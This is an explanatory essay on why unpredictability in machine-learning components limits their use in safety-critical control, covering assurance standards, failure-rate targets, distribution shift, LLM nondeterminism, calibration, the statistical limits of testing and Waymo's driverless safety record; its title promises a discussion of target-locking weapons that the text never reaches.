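# Why unpredictability keeps AI out of safety-critical control, and the case of target-locking weapons

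## What does a safety-critical control loop require of its parts?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway brakes and radiotherapy machines are examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, also classes missile guidance as safety-critical. Engineers let a computer run such a system only when they can show beforehand how it will behave.

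Machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from example data, fits badly with that rule. A trained model can do very well on average even though nobody can predict how it will respond to every input. Regulators and engineers therefore restrict the use of such models where their output directly moves a dangerous machine. Weapons that lock on to a target and steer themselves into it look like an exception, since armed forces deploy them in large numbers. Whether they are an exception depends on what engineers require of an ordinary machine, and why.

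### A pressure vessel

A steel vessel full of gas normally runs at 10 bar, and its wall can withstand 15 (the figures here are invented for illustration). A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, say 12 bar. If the reading is higher, the controller sends a command to an actuator, here a motor that opens a relief valve. Gas escapes, the pressure drops, the next reading is lower, and the controller closes the valve.

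This cycle of sensing, computing, acting and sensing again is a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute NIST on the computers that run physical equipment, gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Each command changes the vessel and therefore the next reading, so one wrong output can lead to a series of them.

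A safety-critical control path is a chain from sensor to physical action in which a wrong output can injure people before anyone corrects it. Software that reads a pressure sensor and drives a motor to open a gas valve is part of such a path. If it misreads 10 bar as 14, it opens the valve, and people find out only after gas escapes. If the same software instead displayed a message telling an operator to open the valve, it could make the same mistake, but the operator could check a second gauge and notice the error before turning the handwheel.

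Software that only advises an operator is safer than software that takes control, but less safe than it looks. If the software misreads 14 bar as 10, no message appears, and an operator who has come to trust the screen may not look at the gauge. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in several countries, warns that people who rely too heavily on an AI system can overlook problems it fails to detect.

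Even when the message appears, people are a modest safeguard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred. A plant owner who claims better than one in ten must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system and provide the evidence required for one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner systems, that nobody can yet put a useful probability on crew error. It instead asks manufacturers to verify that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time.

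### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three phrases to describe a person's role in a control loop. With a human *in the loop*, the valve doesn't move until somebody approves the command. With a human *on the loop*, the controller opens the valve by itself while somebody watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, the controller acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

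Whether an operator is "on the loop" or "out of the loop" depends on time as much as authority. If a fault can burst the vessel in five seconds and the operator needs twenty to work out what is happening, the operator is effectively out of the loop, even with an override button. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because trouble can escalate before operators are aware of it. This problem is hard to avoid. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but also recognises that people may be too slow or too inconsistent for some control tasks, which is why those tasks have automatic controllers.

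The standard levels of driving automation, as the National Academies describe them, show the same gradation. A Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver, provided it stays within conditions fixed in advance, such as dry freeways in daylight. These conditions are called an operational domain, and a promise about a machine's behaviour means little unless it states them.

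### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, understandable

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable. They come apart quite easily.

A system is **deterministic** if it gives the same output every time it gets the same input. It is **predictable** if people can say in advance what it will do in the conditions it will meet. For safety, predictability matters more. The software that produces "random" numbers for computer games is deterministic because it produces the same digits whenever it starts from the same seed, but nobody can name the millionth digit without running it. A spring-loaded valve is predictable but not strictly deterministic. It may open at 11.9 bar on Monday and 12.1 on Tuesday, but an engineer can promise that it will open between 11.5 and 12.5.

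A system is **reliable** if it performs its intended function at a stated rate under stated conditions. HSE defines "safety integrity" in nearly the same terms, as the probability that a safety system does its job under all the stated conditions when needed. A gauge stuck at zero is predictable but not reliable, because it cannot do its job. An image classifier that is right 999 times in 1,000 may be reliable enough for sorting parcels, but it is not predictable if nobody can tell which image it will get wrong.

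A system is **understandable** if people can follow how its parts turn an input into an output. A float switch is easy to understand, but it may still corrode and stick. Engineers need this property least, but it helps them a great deal because someone who can see how a part works can also work out how it will fail.

### How engineers make behaviour predictable

Conventional safety engineering starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how bad it would be. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work up from the parts, asking what happens if a sensor reads low, a motor burns out or a valve jams. To build a fault tree, they work down from an accident, such as a burst vessel, and ask which combinations of failures could have caused it.

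Airliner designers must also assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. For example, if two pressure sensors fail because they share a blocked pipe, that counts as one failure.

This kind of analysis would probably lead to the vessel getting a second relief valve, held shut by a spring, with no software or electricity. HSE recommends this sort of diversity and prefers simple technology to complex. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, lists such mechanical valves as one of several layers of protection, alongside hydraulic, pneumatic and electronic ones. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites often add a safety instrumented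 system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. NIST notes that this system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so it still works if they fail.

The analysis then becomes written requirements. Two for the vessel's controller might read:

- R1: When either sensor reads above 12 bar, command the valve open within 200 milliseconds.
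- R2: When a sensor stops sending, treat the pressure as above 12 bar.

Engineers validate the requirements by asking whether they are the right ones and whether any are missing. A requirement like R2 gets written only because someone asked about a broken wire during the hazard analysis. Engineers also verify the design by checking that it meets the requirements.

Engineers must next make the software traceable by linking every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. R1, for example, is linked to a comparison in the program and to a test that feeds in 12.1 bar and times the response. The links reveal missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and behaviour nobody asked for, where code has no requirement and engineers must either justify it or remove it. This work is tedious, but much of the predictability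 comes from it, because a reviewer can then read the requirements and know what the software is supposed to do in each case they cover.

Testing alone can be enough for a simple device, and the FAA still accepts exhaustive tests there. For a complex system it may not be enough, because engineers may be unable to list all the states or there may be too many tests to run. Software also fails differently from hardware. A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on a test rig, whereas a programming mistake is present from the day somebody makes it and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it.

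Engineers assess software by the process used to write and check it. A part's assurance level depends on how bad its failure would be, and it sets how much evidence the part needs before approval. DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The software for the cabin entertainment screens and the flight controls may be written and checked in almost entirely different ways, even in the same aircraft. This evidence is indirect, because a strict process should leave fewer mistakes but does not show how many remain.

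### How rare is rare enough?

Civil aviation has the best-known targets. The FAA sorts failures by their worst effect and allows each class a maximum average frequency:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
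| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is some 114,000 years of continuous flight. The number has a surprisingly homely origin. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. Later, to save engineers from adding up every hazard on the aircraft, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

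10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each way of losing the aircraft, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also does not accept the number on its own. A manufacturer who calculates one in a billion has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen. This combination of calculation and judgement has a good record. Industry figures for 2022, cited by the National Academies, imply that a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

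Industrial plants use safety integrity levels, or SILs. For equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency trip, the measure is the chance that it fails when called on. For equipment that works all the time, it is dangerous failures per hour. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and a research institute, give the bands in the process industry's standard, IEC 61511:

| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
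|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Traffic lights might need SIL 1. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* notes that critical railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4.

Suppose the vessel's ordinary controls let the pressure run away once in ten years. A trip that only just meets SIL 2 fails one time in a hundred, so a runaway gets past it about once in 1,000 years. If the spring-loaded valve also fails one time in a hundred, a runaway gets past both about once in 100,000 years. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trip and the valve fail independently. A blocked pipe shared by both would remove most of the added protection.

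Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to decide among themselves how much risk is acceptable, because it can't be calculated. Their decision varies with the setting. The National Academies give the example of a single aircraft type, whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use.

### Parts that nobody wrote as rules

A learned component, such as a camera system that picks out pedestrians, gets its behaviour from training on data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions or billions of them, to reduce the model's errors on that data.

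A large language model is a learned component, trained on enormous amounts of text and often images, that replies to requests in ordinary language. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA explains, so that the same question does not always get the same answer, which means the model in that form is not even deterministic.

Agentic software uses a large language model to plan its own steps and operate tools, such as a web browser or another program, to pursue a goal given in words. Because it can act through these tools, its mistakes can include wrong actions as well as the wrong sentences a chatbot might produce.

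If a network trained on years of pressure readings replaced the vessel's comparison with 12 bar, it might well detect a dangerous rise earlier than a fixed threshold would. But an engineer looking for the part of the network that carries out R1 would find only numbers, because training works from examples and not from written requirements. The engineer could not trace R1 any further, and much of the usual argument for approval depends on that tracing.

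Image recognition systems also have much higher failure rates than safety-critical control allows. An error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and the National Academies contrast this with the one-in-a-billion rates required of critical subsystems. The first rate is errors per picture and the second is dangerous failures per hour, and many image recognition errors would do no harm. Still, at a 5 percent error rate, a system labeling ten pictures a second would get one wrong every two seconds on average.

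## In what sense are machine-learning systems unpredictable?

Learned components are unpredictable for several reasons, most of which do not involve chance. Some of this unpredictability appears even in a straight-line fit, one of the simplest models to train.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x². An engineer who doesn't know this has plenty of measurements for x between 0 and 1, and she asks a learning algorithm for the straight line with the smallest average squared error. The algorithm adjusts two numbers, the line's slope and its height, and arrives at

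y = x − 1/6.

Over that range, the line is a decent model. Its error is largest at the two ends, where it is too low by 1/6, and in the middle it is too high by 1/12. It will do just as well if the engineer tests it on new measurements from the same range.

At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. She can't tell from the output that 2.83 is wrong, because the formula produces a number for every x and this one looks like all the others. The line is also deterministic, so it will give 2.83 at x = 3 every time.

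Here the engineer could plot the line, see where her measurements stop, and refuse to use the line beyond that point. She can't do this with a camera image because it contains hundreds of thousands of numbers.

Errors can also appear between training examples. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) fits a more flexible curve through eleven slightly inaccurate points from the same parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where the points are close together but drifts away from it in a gap between two of them. A deep neural network is more flexible still, and its output could swing wildly in such a gap.

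### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers use machine learning when nobody can write the rule for a task. For example, no one has managed to define in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers use thousands of labelled pictures in place of a written requirement.

This leaves nothing complete to check the network against. Pai (2025) states the problem formally in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. The network computes a function f from inputs to outputs, and it is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where g is the true function. But g is usually unknown, which is why developers train a network.

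*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean that describes the link from requirements to implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". An engineer can require a network to find 99 percent of pedestrians, and training may achieve that, but neither the requirement nor the training determines which 1 percent it will miss.

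Engineers also cannot find the missing cases by inspecting the network. Networks extract useful features from images, as the National Academies note, but it is hard to tell how a network defines those features or where they stop applying. Even a network that makes no errors on its training data may make them on new images.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. One example is training a model on x between 0 and 1, then using it at x = 3. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the more practical example of a network trained on clean, sunny-day images that performs poorly in the rain. A shift can change how familiar objects look or introduce kinds of object that were not in the training data.

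The obvious remedy, having the system compare each input with its training data and refuse anything too different, is hard to implement. Measured pixel by pixel, every image is quite far from every other image, so the National Academies find it difficult even to define what a set of training images covers. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, a single threshold that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones is often unrealistic.

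Shift can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested object detectors on deliberately misleading scenes, first with familiar data and then with street images from a different source. On the familiar data, several models failed mostly by missing the object. On the new data they missed far fewer objects, but their overall failure rate fell much less, because they now put the object in the wrong place or misidentified it. Detectors limited to a fixed list of categories showed this change much less. Other equipment may be able to catch a missing detection, but it has no way to catch a wrong one.

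### Small changes that flip the answer

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, and its answer changes abruptly at the boundaries. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which AlexNet, an image network from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus. Adding a faint pattern leaves the photograph looking the same to a person, but AlexNet then labels it an ostrich. This works because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each one, all favouring "ostrich", add up to a large move across the boundary.

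Somebody has to design a pattern like that, but ordinary image processing can also cause problems. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on the models' output.

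Performance does not always decline gradually enough to give a warning. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied changes to images at increasing strengths. Image classifiers failed at a steady rate as snow got heavier, but with a cartoon effect most failures came at about the same strength. Aircraft are unlikely to encounter a cartoon effect, but an engineer who had tested only milder versions of it would have had little warning of the failures at higher strengths.

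### Random sampling and rounding in language models

Large language models have further sources of variation that an image classifier normally lacks. This difference matters because a criticism of one type of AI system does not always apply to another, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a simplified customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the conversion:

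| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A decoder that always picks the most probable token will look up the order every time. A sampling decoder picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so at temperature 1 it does something else in more than a third of runs and denies the request in about one run in fifty. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice can change everything after it.

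Engineers can remove this randomness, because the draws usually come from a seeded generator. If the seed, the model, the input and the arithmetic stay the same, so does the output. Hydari and Iqbal therefore consider it "imprecise to say that a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model of this kind) "is inherently stochastic".

Variation in the arithmetic is harder to eliminate. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce different text even with sampling switched off, depending on what else the server is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the reason as "not stochastic, but numerical".

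A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. They ran four small language models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which use more memory.

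### Is machine learning inherently random?

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems are inherently unpredictable, and for this reason they urge caution in military use. A learning algorithm looks for the parameters that make the training data most likely. The trained model therefore represents a probability distribution over outputs, and for any input it returns a likely one. An output that is likely given the data may still be false, so the method produces some errors that even careful engineering cannot remove.

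The paper illustrates this with a riddle. Someone told a language model that a surgeon who "is the boy's father" refuses to operate on the boy because he is his son, then asked who the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a similar riddle, common on the web, which is meant to expose the assumption that surgeons are men. A person who read the question carefully would be unlikely to make this mistake, and the paper concludes that military users should not expect a machine's errors to resemble human ones. Since the model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones, people who can check its results independently must stay actively involved in decisions.

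Similarly, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls all such modelling "stochastic by nature", and *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) calls machine learning "fundamentally stochastic".

One problem with this view is that a trained network normally does not change. Stadelmann and colleagues themselves explain that engineers fix the parameters before deployment and that widely used systems do not go on learning. Pai concludes that the same input always produces the same response, right or wrong. A network that misreads an image today will misread that exact image tomorrow, just as the line always gives 2.83 at x = 3. Chance does affect training, because the algorithm starts from random parameters and selects training examples at random, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes. Chance also affects which inputs the network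 receives from the world, and nobody can list these in advance, but neither source of chance makes the finished network random.

This reply seems right. A fixed network repeats its errors on the same image, so engineers cannot reduce them by running it three times and taking a majority vote, as they could if the errors were random from one run to the next. They can, however, replay a recorded failure exactly and study it. Making a language model fully repeatable would not make its answers any easier to foresee, since it might simply answer "mother" every time.

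Most of what *The stochastic nature of machine learning* calls stochastic is deterministic behaviour that people cannot foresee. This is more of a problem for the paper's title than for its argument, because the riddle, the gap in the fitted curve and the confident answer to an unfamiliar input all come from learning by example, whether or not chance is involved. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) likewise treats unpredictability as intrinsic even to "frozen" systems.

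The confusion can also make one part of certification look harder than it is. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* holds that neural networks break the assumption in aviation's software standard that the same input gives the same output. A frozen image classifier can satisfy that assumption, but a language model that samples its output does not. Neither offers a way to trace its behaviour back to a written requirement.

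### Predictable totals, unpredictable cases

An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Error rates work in much the same way. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by taking every input that the model gets wrong and adding up how often each of them occurs:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over all inputs x where f(x) ≠ g(x).

The model's response to each x is fixed. The probability comes entirely from how often each x turns up.

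Suppose a network reads signs beside airport taxiways (again with invented figures):

| Conditions | Network's error rate | Share of images, dry airport | Share of images, rainy airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Dusk | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| Heavy rain | 30% | 1% | 30% |

At the dry airport the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.48%, or about 48 errors in every 10,000 images. That rate may hold steady for years, although nobody can predict which images the network will get wrong. At the rainy airport the same network, unchanged, gets about 9 percent of images wrong. An error rate therefore describes a network together with its operational domain, and it can become badly wrong when the weather changes.

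Engineers can still use such rates. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they approach a no-entry sign while taxiing. Starting from the safety target for the whole system, he allows the learned component a failure probability of at most 2 in 10,000 per flight. From that he calculates how often the network may miss the sign in a single image, given that it has twelve images to find it. The method depends on a careful description of which inputs occur and how often.

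### Are newer models more robust?

Recent vision models do well on older robustness tests such as ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt in *LAION-C* that these results mean much, because developers now train vision models on enormous collections of web images that already include blurred and badly compressed pictures. The test may therefore no longer contain anything unfamiliar to these models.

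They therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 models on them. Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied far more between models. People found the images hard too. In a laboratory experiment with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best humans, whereas humans had done better in earlier studies of this kind. Models have therefore improved, even on unfamiliar distortions, but a good score on an old test is weak evidence of that improvement.

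Larger image classifiers also held up better in *CNS-Bench*, although this was partly because they were more accurate to begin with. But size has not closed the gap, as every vision-language model tested in *OODBench* (2026) scored significantly lower on its hard set of unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Such models, which take both images and text as input, can also be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. Public scores may hide the problem, because most benchmarks still use everyday photographs much like the training data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of a question, so it is hard to tell whether a model would give the same answer to a paraphrase.

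### Can their stated confidence be trusted?

An unpredictable component would be much easier to manage if it reported when it was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the real chance of success was 9.6 percent. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had about a quarter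 as much calibration error on this task as ordinary chat models.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen somewhat newer models on 200 questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is zero, and someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester, who scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser would. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini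 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

Calibration was far worse on problems at the limit of a model's ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. For the 87 that proved suitable, its average forecast was 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, an impressive mathematical result but far short of the forecast. However, letting the model pick its own problems probably favoured those whose difficulty it had underestimated. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70.

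*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate the corners of a runway and estimate its own error for each one. The estimates were well calibrated on the researchers' dataset of runway images. However, the researchers warn that good calibration can be expected only where the network generalises well, and that on unfamiliar images the network may be "highly confident yet severely incorrect". They therefore added a separate check that rejects the network's output if the corners do not fit the known shape of the runway.

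## Why can testing not settle whether a learned component is safe?

Testing may be enough to show that a learned component meets a modest safety target, but no practical amount of testing can show that its failure rate is as low as civil aviation requires. This limit follows from a short calculation and applies to every kind of software.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a part has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials in a row is

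(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The engineers want a test so long that a bad part would probably fail it. By convention they often choose 95 percent confidence, which means that a part with a failure probability of p or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3/p.

To show that a valve sticks less than once in 100 uses, for example, an engineer needs about 300 uses without a failure. The same rule works for hours of operation:

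| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 demands (the bottom of SIL 2) | 300 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 2 flights in 10,000 (Pai's taxiway sign reader) | 15,000 flights |
| Fails less than once in 10 million hours (the FAA's limit for "hazardous") | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours (the FAA's limit for "catastrophic") | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

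An airline could plausibly collect 15,000 flights, so testing may well be enough for the sign reader, which only warns a pilot. For the last row, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years. Both figures assume that no failures occur during the test. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

Two papers made this problem well known in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) started from the same formula and considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

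Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for some time without failing. They concluded that the program has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An observer who wants even odds on a billion failure-free hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. Their method and the one behind the 3/p rule usually agree to within a factor of ten, which makes little difference when testing falls short by a factor of many thousands.

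The amount of testing needed depends on how often the system receives inputs, so testing is practical for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that takes one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so it would need far more testing.

Simulation also helps. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the simulator may be unrealistic, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may be incorrect. For a camera system, the marking usually depends on images that people have labelled.

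### Why ordinary software gets approved anyway

The derivation doesn't depend on how the component works internally, so it applies to a ten-line valve program as much as to a neural network. It applies even if the component is deterministic, because its inputs still depend on the outside world.

Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers kept repairing as it failed during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Engineers fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this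 out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

Testing two programs separately can't show how rarely both will fail at once, even if different teams wrote them for the same job. Suppose each program fails in one hour out of 30,000. Testing each one would take 90,000 hours, which is practical with ten computers and a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure in only about one hour out of 900 million, but, as with the vessel's trip and relief valve, this is valid only if the failures are independent. Experiments have shown that such programs don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail.

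Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, which engineers calculate only for hardware. For software, evidence of a strict development process normally takes their place.

Littlewood and Strigini are not very impressed by this. Suppose a development method has produced ultra-reliable software in all n of its previous projects, and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand. The chance that it succeeds again is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. In 2011 they found little hard evidence for how well the recommended practices work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* also notes that IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such levels are difficult to demonstrate that way.

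The usual approval of critical software therefore rests partly on judgement, and it is fair to ask why a learned component should not be approved the same way. The 2011 article contains a good answer, although it isn't about machine learning. Careful specification, review and proof are evidence that a program may have no faults. If it has none, it will not fail however long it runs, and nobody needs to measure its failure rate. A reviewer can seriously believe that a program that compares a pressure reading with 12 bar has no faults.

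The developers of an image classifier that gets 1 percent of its test pictures wrong already know that it makes errors. Its safety therefore depends on how often those errors will cause harm, and testing can't establish that rate for the strictest safety targets.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are the best available test of this reasoning, because learned components steer them in public and people count the crashes.

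In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

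Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo considers this too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a verdict on them takes fewer miles. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
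|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row includes an upward adjustment for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. The airbag row has no such adjustment and shows the same reduction, so the reduction doesn't seem to depend on the adjustment.

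*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found 68 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

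This is strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries on city streets, but much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already paused them after similar incidents in May, made changes, and gradually resumed them in late July. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

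Later in November Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

According to Waymo, the recent freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not affect the crash statistics. A crash rate measures harm that has already occurred, and a dangerous behavior may not show up in it until it causes a crash.

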